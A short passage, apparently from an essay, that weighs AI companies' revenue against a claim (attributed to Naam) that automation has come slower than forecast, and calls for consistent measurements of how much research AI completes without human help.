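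AI companies' revenue complicates Naam's case. Even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey predicted only about half of what the companies earned, and customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. But customers may value an assistant that needs constant supervision. To settle whether automation has been slower than forecast, outsiders would need regular measurements of how much research AI completes without human help, using the same definition each time.
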